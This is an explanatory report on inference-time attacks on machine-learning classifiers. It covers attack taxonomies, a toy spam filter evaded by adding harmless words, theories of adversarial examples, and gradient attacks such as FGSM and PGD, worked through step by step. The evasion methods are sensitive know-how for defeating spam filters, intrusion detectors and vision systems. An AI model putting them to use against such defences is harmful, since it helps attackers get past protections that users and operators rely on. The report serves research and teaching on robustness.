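# Exploratory attacks on deployed models: inputs crafted to force an output the attacker chose

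## What is an exploratory attack on a deployed model?

An exploratory attack targets a machine-learning model only through the inputs it receives, without changing the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model. The attacker tries either to make the model give a desired output or to extract information that its owner meant to keep private. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until it reaches the inbox, or a vandal might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. A customer might also send thousands of inputs to a paid prediction service in order to rebuild the model behind it. Researchers distinguish these attacks from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or the procedure from which the model learns.

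The name "exploratory attack" comes from a taxonomy that Berkeley computer scientists published in 2006, when the likely targets were spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in). Both are classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Much of the exact theory still concerns classifiers, and the basic terms are easiest to define for them.

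### From training to a label

A classifier has two stages, training and deployment. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimize a measure of error on a set of examples, usually labeled with the right answers. *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, writes the trained model as a function hθ(x), where x is the input and θ the parameters. Once the owner deploys the model, θ stays fixed, and the model computes hθ(x) for inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers call this second stage deployment, inference time or test time.

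In practice, training and deployment can overlap. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), who introduced the original taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call a system that keeps training while in use an "online learner" and point out that this may make poisoning easier. A message written to get past a filter can also change the filter if the operator later retrains on it. The attack is exploratory to the extent that the attacker targets the current filter and does not rely on the retraining.

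An e-mail classifier receives a list of numbers, called features, that an earlier step computes from the message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes several ways to compute features from the same text: recording whether each word occurs, recording how frequent each word is compared with ordinary language, or counting every run of n characters. The classifier cannot use information that the features leave out. The paper compares the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" with the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which single words occur gets the same input from both.

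Suppose, then, a very small spam filter with three features. Let *a* be the number of sales words in a message, *b* the number of links, and *c* the number of words typical of mail between colleagues. The filter computes

score = 3a + b − 2c

and flags the message as spam when the score exceeds 4. The parameters of this model are the three weights 3, 1 and −2 and the threshold 4. An attacker wants to send a message with two sales words, one link and no colleague words, which in features is (2, 1, 0). Its score is 3·2 + 1 − 0 = 7, and the filter flags it.

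The score is the number the model computes. The label, here "spam" or "not spam", is the result of comparing this number with the threshold. Real classifiers commonly work in the same two steps. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the label as the result of applying a threshold to a continuous function of the input. The paper studies the support vector machine, a standard classifier in security work. Its simplest version has the same structure as the toy filter: a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, whose sign alone decides the class.

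The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches. For the toy filter, it is the flat plane 3a + b − 2c = 4 in the three-dimensional space whose axes are *a*, *b* and *c*. Messages on the side where the score is above 4 go to the spam folder. All others reach the inbox, including those on the plane itself, such as (1, 1, 0). Because the counts are whole numbers, the lowest score the filter flags is 5. The weights set the plane's tilt, and the threshold sets its position. The boundary of a neural network that classifies photographs is curved, lies in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and is too complicated to write in one line.

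The attacker's message has to lose at least three points to pass. If the attacker adds two words that colleagues use, the features become (2, 1, 2) and the score falls to 6 + 1 − 4 = 3. The message now reaches the inbox with both sales words and the link still in it, and the filter has not changed. Spammers did this, and researchers named the trick a "good word attack". Barreno and colleagues remark in their 2010 paper that a disguised advertisement may sell less than a plain one, which limits how much disguise is useful to the spammer. The attacker's cost measures how far the crafted input departs from the one the attacker would ideally have sent.

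An attacker usually cannot set the features directly. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a car that recognises traffic signs. A camera photographs the sign, software stores the picture as a file and converts it into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the model turns the array into a probability for each class of sign, and another component turns the most probable class into a command to the brakes. The attacker may control only the physical sign. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) make the same point in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticising theory of the time for assuming that attackers could choose feature values freely. Many different objects can share one set of features, and some sets of features match no real object. For instance, the spammer in the example must write an actual e-mail, which cannot contain a negative number of links.

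### What the attacker knows and sees

An attacker queries a deployed model by submitting an input to see its answer. Whether the attacker needs queries depends on what they already know.

An attacker who knows the numbers 3, 1, −2 and 4 can do the sum above on paper and send a single message that passes. This is a white-box attack, made with knowledge of the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's answers. If the mail system returned the score, the attacker would learn from a 7 that the message was three points too high, and from a second query how much one colleague word changes the score. If it returned only the label, the attacker would learn that the message failed but not by how much. Searching for the boundary with either kind of query requires its own techniques. An attacker who gets no answers can still guess, or build a similar filter and practise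 on that.

An attacker may know everything about a model, nothing, or something in between. Biggio and colleagues list five things an attacker may or may not have: the training set, knowledge of how real objects are turned into features, the learning algorithm, the parameters it learned, and feedback from the deployed classifier. The second is easy to overlook. A spammer who knows the weight −2 but not which words the filter counts as typical of colleagues does not know which words to add.

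Researchers define "white-box" differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has any information about the model or its original training data. The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge, including knowledge of the training data and the model's design. Its reference taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and none. For most purposes the parameters matter most, so "white-box" here means that the attacker has them.

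Operators do not publish their spam filters, but researchers still study attackers who know everything about them, partly because such an attacker is the worst case. A defence that survives this attacker does not work merely because the attacker is ignorant. Another reason is that secrets leak. Papernot and colleagues mention models that companies compress and ship to smartphones, where anybody with the skill can reverse-engineer the software and read the parameters. Biggio and colleagues accept secrecy but object to systems whose security relies on a secret that the designer cannot justify or keep. They note that analysts therefore often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features.

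### How the definition took shape

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. *Security violation* separates attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. *Specificity* ranges from attacks that concern one particular input to indiscriminate ones, in which any input that gets through will do. They used "attack" for what someone does to the learning system and "intrusion" for what someone does to the computer behind it. In these terms, the spammer attacks the filter by tailoring the advertisement to get past it, and the advertisement alone is not an attack.

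The paper of 2010 set the three axes within a game between a defender and an attacker. The exploratory version goes as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a set of training data into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A, which will determine the inputs that the classifier has to deal with in use.
3. Chance supplies a training set X from a distribution over which the attacker has no control.
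4. Training on X produces the classifier f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure takes X and f, or as much of them as the attacker can find out, and produces a new distribution of inputs.
6. A set of test inputs E comes from this new distribution, and the players add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over every input x in E, where f(x) is the label that the classifier gives and y is the true one.

By default, the attacker in this game gains whatever the defender loses. In the small example, H is the method that fitted the weights to old mail, f is the rule "flag if 3a + b − 2c exceeds 4", and A might be the instruction "take the sales pitch and add colleague words until it passes". The set E then contains the message (2, 1, 2), for which y is "spam" and f(x) is "not spam", and the cost function counts this mistake as a loss for the defender.

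The order of the moves explains much of the attacker's advantage. The defender must choose H before seeing any crafted input. The attacker also moves before the classifier exists, but chooses a procedure rather than a specific message, and that procedure can take the finished classifier into account. Most learning methods assume that the inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, and it lets a developer infer from a low error in training that the error in service will also be low. In step 5, the attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. A filter may make hardly any mistakes on ordinary mail and still fail on every message written to evade it.

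The causative game differs only in that the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the training distribution in step 3. Either game can also be played repeatedly, with both players remembering the earlier rounds. Biggio and colleagues describe such a sequence. The filter learns to treat "cheap" as a sign of spam, spammers write "che4p" instead, the operator retrains on the new messages, and the filter learns to treat "che4p" as a sign of spam too.

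Definitions of an exploratory attack differ in how much they emphasize exploration. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues defined exploratory attacks as those that use techniques "such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information". Five years later, Huang and colleagues kept that emphasis on discovery and widened it to information about the detector "or its training data". The 2010 paper instead emphasizes exploiting a classifier's errors without affecting its training. Probing is one way to find those errors, and an attacker with enough prior knowledge can skip it. Biggio and colleagues define an exploratory attack as one that affects only the data on which the classifier is tested. A spammer who knows the weights and sends one well-made message carries out an exploratory attack under the last two definitions, even though he explores nothing in the ordinary sense.

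Papernot and colleagues use "exploratory" in two ways in the same paper. In the introduction, they use "exploratory attacks" only for attacks that induce outputs, and call those that extract the model "oracle attacks". In the threat model, a few pages later, they use "exploratory" for attacks at inference time in general, which do not tamper with the model and "either cause it to produce adversary selected outputs" or collect evidence about the model's characteristics.

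Authors use "exploratory" in more than one sense. The rest of this report uses the broad sense from Papernot and colleagues' threat model. An exploratory attack acts only through inputs to a deployed model and does not alter its training, whatever the attacker's goal. This definition depends only on what the attacker does, so we don't have to decide whether a spammer who sends ninety-nine test messages and then a real one has explored the filter or evaded it.

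NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, makes much the same distinctions in different terms. It divides attacks into those at training time and those at deployment time. In *evasion*, a deployment-time attack, the attacker alters an input to change the model's prediction to the one they want, while keeping the input similar to the original by some measure of distance. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Evasion is now the usual name for an exploratory attack on a classifier's integrity.

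### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security has long divided the properties an attacker can violate into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Writers on machine learning adopted these terms, though not always with the same meanings.

Barreno and colleagues define an attack on integrity as one that produces false negatives. In a detector, a false negative is hostile input that the detector fails to flag, like the message (2, 1, 2). This definition works for filters but fails elsewhere. A stranger who wants a face-recognition system to accept him as an employee needs a false positive, a match where there should be none, and Papernot and colleagues count this too as an attack on integrity. Their definition covers any output or behaviour the attacker chooses, as well as subtler aims, such as lowering the confidence of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only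 above a certain level. It is the better definition because it also applies to models with many classes and to models that do not classify at all.

The 2006 taxonomy had no separate violation for stealing information. Huang and colleagues added one in 2011, called privacy, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information that went into the learning. A spammer who works out the weights 3, 1 and −2 by seeing which test messages the filter blocks has obtained confidential information about the model. Model extraction is the full-scale version of this. An attacker can also obtain confidential information about the data, for example by telling from the filter's responses that a particular letter was in the training mail.

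Papernot and colleagues distinguish confidentiality from privacy by who distrusts whom. A trading firm that does not trust the users of its market model wants the parameters kept confidential. Patients whose records trained a diagnostic model want their data kept private from other users and perhaps from the model's owner. The methods of attack are largely the same. Vassilev and colleagues put both under "privacy" but note that "confidentiality" is the more common term in traditional cybersecurity. This report uses "confidentiality" for both because it is clearer for a category that includes a company's trade secrets. An attack on confidentiality makes a model reveal its parameters, its behaviour as a whole, its hidden instructions or its training data. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds a further aim, misuse, in which a user gets round the owner's restrictions on using the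 system.

The meaning of "targeted" has also changed. Barreno and colleagues apply it to the input. A spammer who needs to get one particular advertisement through mounts a targeted attack, while one who would settle for any of fifty mounts an indiscriminate attack. Papernot and colleagues report that in the later literature on adversarial examples the word refers to the output, so a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. The newer distinction makes no difference for a spam filter, because a model with two labels has only one wrong answer. For road signs, it matters a good deal whether the car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign in particular or for just any other sign.

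An attack on availability keeps legitimate users from getting timely and reliable service, for instance by making a filter reject so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. Exploratory attacks of this kind get little attention because, as Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2010, an attacker who cannot influence training can deny service more easily in other ways, such as flooding the victim's inbox. Papernot and colleagues add that availability is ill defined for a model considered in isolation. Vassilev and colleagues single out one exception, the energy-latency attack, which uses queries to increase the time and electricity a model uses.

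## Why can a small change to an input carry it across the decision boundary?

An input crosses the decision boundary when a change closes the gap between its score and the threshold. How far the input has to move depends on how strongly the score responds to each feature, and on how one measures the size of a change. For a flat boundary the answer is exact:

distance to the boundary = gap in score ÷ size of the weights

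The spam filter in the previous section flags a message when 3a + b − 2c exceeds 4. The message (2, 1, 0) scores 7, so its gap is 3. How we measure the change determines how we measure the weights.

| What counts as the size of a change | Size of the weights 3, 1, −2 | Distance | Shortest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all changes (ℓ1) | largest weight: 3 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | one sales word fewer |
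| Ordinary straight-line distance (ℓ2) | √(9 + 1 + 4) ≈ 3.74 | 3 ÷ 3.74 ≈ 0.80 | *a* down 0.64, *b* down 0.21, *c* up 0.43 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | sum of sizes: 6 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | *a* and *b* down 0.5, *c* up 0.5 |

If the size of a change is measured by its total, the attacker should put all of it into the feature with the largest weight. If it is measured by the largest change to any single feature, the attacker should change every feature at once, because changing the others by the same amount does not increase the measured size. Nobody can remove 0.64 of a word from an e-mail, so the last two rows are idealisations for spam. A pixel's brightness can change by a very small fraction, and most work on images uses one of these two measures.

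All three measures assign the same cost to changing a sales word and changing a colleague word, but for a spammer these costs differ. Suppose that removing a sales word costs 4, because the advertisement then sells less, while removing a link or adding a colleague word costs 1. Each unit of cost then lowers the score by 0.75 points through sales words, 1 point through links and 2 points through colleague words. The lowest-cost way to lose three points is to add 1.5 colleague words at a cost of 1.5, compared with 4 for removing one sales word. Since words must be whole, the spammer adds two, which gives the message (2, 1, 2) that got through before.

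### The effect of many features

With three features, the attacker has to make changes that a reader could notice. Suppose instead that a linear classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and the attacker changes every feature by 0.01. If the attacker raises each feature with a positive weight and lowers each one with a negative weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the direction of each change is random, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

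If the features vary independently and have a typical size of 1, the scores of ordinary inputs spread around their average by about √10,000, or 100. Changing each feature by one per cent can also shift an input's score by 100, which is about as far as ordinary scores typically lie from the average.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this calculation. With *n* features, weights of average size *m* and a change of ε in each feature, the worst case moves the score by εmn. This shift grows with *n*, even though no feature changes by more than ε. Training with random noise gives little protection against such a change. In the paper's test, a network trained on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the crafted images, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

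A neural network isn't linear, so the calculation doesn't settle why networks are fragile. Researchers have proposed several explanations but had not agreed on one by 2026, partly because the explanations answer somewhat different questions, such as why adversarial examples exist, why they are so easy to find, and why training doesn't remove them.

### Networks that are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that respond in a nearly linear way because such networks are easier to train, and a network that is nearly linear around an input has the same weakness as the linear classifier.

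Their evidence was an attack based on this idea. It computes the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error, all in a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used a step of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also showed an example on a network that classifies photographs, using a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record. One straight step should not work so often if the score curved sharply around each image.

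*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether local linearity explains these attacks. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between them. If local linearity were the full explanation, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack's direction crosses more borders than one in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding does rule out exact linearity between the two images, but the broader conclusion seems too strong, since a score can still climb steadily through many regions if neighbouring slopes are similar.

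Theory supports a looser version of the linearity explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. Near-linearity therefore explains why attackers find these inputs so easily better than it explains why the inputs persist after training. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a deep network can at least represent a function that resists small changes.

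### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of explanations starts from the geometry of the input space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task that they could analyze exactly. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

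Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole. Even a cap covering only 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so most points are close to an error. Errors covering the same area in any other shape would be even closer on average.

Gilmer and colleagues approximate the best achievable average distance as Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where μ is the error rate, *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10 and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23, so making a hundred thousand times fewer mistakes only slightly more than doubles the distance an input must move to fool the classifier.

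Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for any classifier whatever. Take a class of inputs on a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier that assigns at most half of the sphere to that class. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of an input with another label, with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

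Here V is the class's highest density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. If the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2, and with 1,001 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the probability is above 99%.

The main objection to the geometric account is that real images are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so real classes are highly concentrated, V is enormous and the guarantee can become empty. Shafahi and colleagues showed that dimension alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. Enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels raises the number of dimensions, but the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. Both sets have ten classes, but classifiers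 of the photographs were far easier to fool.

Gilmer and colleagues found a gap on MNIST as well. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from the digits to the set. For a real network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was only 1.3, so the network is much more fragile than its error rate requires. Even on the spheres, errors are avoidable. One simple network reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method for learning a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, concludes that the geometry of the sphere likely does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

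A newer version of the argument relies on the high dimension of the network's classes rather than that of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) considered all the images to which a network gives a certain label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by adjusting random noise until it met this threshold, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and most look like noise to a person. If the "cat" set extends through nearly the whole space, then every picture of a dog has some "cat" image close by.

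This hypothesis predicts that networks with smaller sets should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions by the same measure. The hypothesis fits the evidence better than the sphere theorems do, because it allows real images to be concentrated while the network accepts many inputs beyond them. However, its support consists of a correlation and a calculation for idealised ellipsoids. Training for robustness might shrink the sets as a side effect. A stronger test would shrink the sets directly and check whether the networks become more robust.

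### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. They claim that ordinary images contain many features that are useful but not robust, which are faint patterns that people do not notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns these too, and an attacker can make them indicate the wrong label with a small change to the input.

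"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which a network was trained on pictures that seemed to be mislabelled. Each training picture was altered slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, and was then given the false label. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". A new network was trained on these pictures and tested on normal, unaltered ones. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the original network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the false labels were picked at random, and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Training on the original data gave 95.3%.

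The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence. Some visible dog shape might survive in the randomly labelled data and help the new network, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect of this kind. But under the fixed rule, visible shapes point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on real pictures.

This experiment shows that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that networks can use them, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, from which a new network cannot learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves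 that various image-type networks with random weights also have adversarial examples. Patterns learned from data can't explain these, because the networks haven't been trained.

Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

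Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a mechanism inside the network. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A hundred features cannot all have perpendicular directions in a space of 20 dimensions, so activating one also slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active and this interference stays small. An attacker can change many features slightly at once so that their interference adds up on one target, just as small changes add up in the sum over 10,000 features.

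In toy networks of that size, Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely the features occur. More superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second, simpler model could reconstruct the network's internal activity. The activity of more robust versions was easier to reconstruct, as the hypothesis predicts.

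Gorton and Lewis can also account for the relabelling experiment by supposing that the small alterations carry interfering combinations of useful features. Their toy experiments provide the most direct causal evidence among the recent tests, because they changed superposition, the supposed cause, and observed the effect. Nobody has yet done the same in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis also do not claim that superposition is the only factor.

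### Too little training data

A classifier may be fragile to small changes because it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many are needed in a simple case. Two classes form round, overlapping clouds in *d* dimensions, with noise set so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. To resist a change of ε in every feature, for a fixed ε that isn't too small, a learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, so quadrupling the number of dimensions about doubles the requirement. No learning algorithm can reduce this requirement by more than a logarithmic factor.

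In their experiment on CIFAR-10, as one would expect, a network trained on adversarial examples resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones, although it classified about 87% of unaltered new images correctly. That 47% was the best published result in 2018. A 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested resists attacks on 71% of new images.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes. When nearly every feature takes one of two values, as with the mostly black or white pixels in MNIST, a classifier can round each value before using it and needs no extra data. For some tasks, however, no amount of data is enough to make a classifier both robust and accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed such a task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*,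 and it became the standard argument that robustness can reduce accuracy.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues describe a classification task in which one feature agrees with the true label 95% of the time, and an attacker limited to small changes cannot reverse it. The task also has many weak features that each lean slightly towards the right answer but are almost useless alone. If there are 10,000 of them, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has the same lean but noise of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, which is small compared with the noise in each feature. This changes the lean to −0.03 and makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time.

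To exceed 95% accuracy on this task, a classifier has to use the weak features, which the attacker controls. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate of δ on normal inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% accuracy on normal inputs can therefore get at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can get at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with or without an attack. The limit comes from the task itself, so more training data does not raise it.

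Measurements on real images have often shown the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples lowered normal accuracy when they used the full training sets, but could raise it when they used few training examples, especially on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that such training cut one network's normal error rate on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%.

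*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the conflict is inherent. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give every point the label of the nearest class, and no change smaller than r will produce an error. For the concentric spheres, the rule "inner sphere if the distance from the centre is below 1.15" is always right and tolerates any change shorter than 0.15. The classes overlap in the task Tsipras and colleagues used, so the two results are compatible, but the papers differ on which case real images resemble. A person can usually tell a dog from a cat despite a little noise, which suggests the classes are separated, but some benchmark images are ambiguous even to people.

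Training may not find a perfect classifier even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which perfect accuracy and perfect robustness are both possible, yet standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only training against an attacker produces the robust one. Gorton and Lewis suggest a different reason for the loss of accuracy observed in robust networks. If superposition lets a network store more features, then reducing it to make the network robust leaves less capacity for the task. The loss of accuracy would then depend on the size of the network as well as on the data, and might be smaller in a larger network.

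## How does an attacker who knows the model compute the input?

An attacker who knows a model's parameters can treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Given an input x and a label *t* that the attacker wants, the task is to find a change δ that

minimizes the size of δ, subject to h(x + δ) = *t*, with x + δ still a valid input.

For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an input is valid if every pixel stays within that range. An untargeted attacker replaces the condition h(x + δ) = *t* with h(x + δ) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the true label.

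When the boundary is flat, the distance formula solves the problem exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers have to search for the input. The label is a poor guide for that search because it changes only when the input crosses the boundary. Attackers therefore use a quantity that varies smoothly, usually the loss, which measures how badly the model's output matches a given label. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Developers compute gradients by backpropagation when they train a network, and use them to adjust its parameters. An attacker can use the same method to adjust the input while keeping the parameters fixed.

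### The first gradient attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the problem in this form for image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimized

c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, *t*)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is too high, the cheapest solution leaves the picture almost as it was and the label doesn't switch. If c is too low, the picture changes more than it needs to. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest image that works. The solver was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves.

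Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a photograph classifier, and got it to label pictures of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On handwritten digits, they compared crafted changes with random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. With crafted changes of about 0.06, none were.

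Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) reversed the problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They fixed a maximum distance from the original input and searched within it for the input with the lowest "malicious" score. They did this because an input that only just crosses the boundary fails if the operator moves the threshold slightly, so an attacker should use any remaining distance to lower the score further.

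Biggio and colleagues' algorithm takes small steps down the gradient of the score and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the input back to the region's edge. It worked well on support vector machines, but the neural networks in their test seemed much harder to fool. The networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that favors inputs similar to known legitimate ones, which gave the search a direction to follow. The attack then evaded the networks more often, which showed that much of their apparent robustness had come from the search failing.

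### One step or many

Solving a full optimization problem for every image was slow. The single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test their linearity hypothesis, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, *y*))

Here J is the loss for the true label *y*, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, +1 or −1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label *t* and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to make that loss smaller.

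A maxout network, a design of the time built from nearly linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. A convolutional version trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. Both results are from 2014, and neither network had any defence.

A single step relies on the slopes staying roughly the same over the whole distance. To see how this can fail, suppose an attacker may change two pixels by at most 1 unit each, and that changes of u and v raise the loss by

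2u − v + 3uv

Suppose also that the label becomes wrong once the loss has risen by more than 2.5. At the start, the slope is 2 for u and −1 for v, so the fast gradient sign method raises u by 1 and lowers v by 1. The loss changes by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the attack fails. The result is different if the attacker moves by 0.5 at a time and recomputes the slopes after every move.

| Step | u | v | Slope for u | Slope for v | Rise in loss |
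|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

After the first step, the slope for v changes sign, so the attack starts moving v in the opposite direction. The label is wrong from step 3 onwards, and the rise of 4 at step 4 is the largest possible within the budget.

This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with turning the fast gradient sign method into a series of smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version with random starting points, which runs as follows.

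1. Choose a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.
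6. Start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

Restarts matter because a run can get stuck. In the example with two pixels, a run that starts at u = −0.9 and v = −0.8 goes straight to the corner where both are −1. The loss there has risen by only 2, which is not enough to change the label, but the run stays there because every permitted move would lower the loss.

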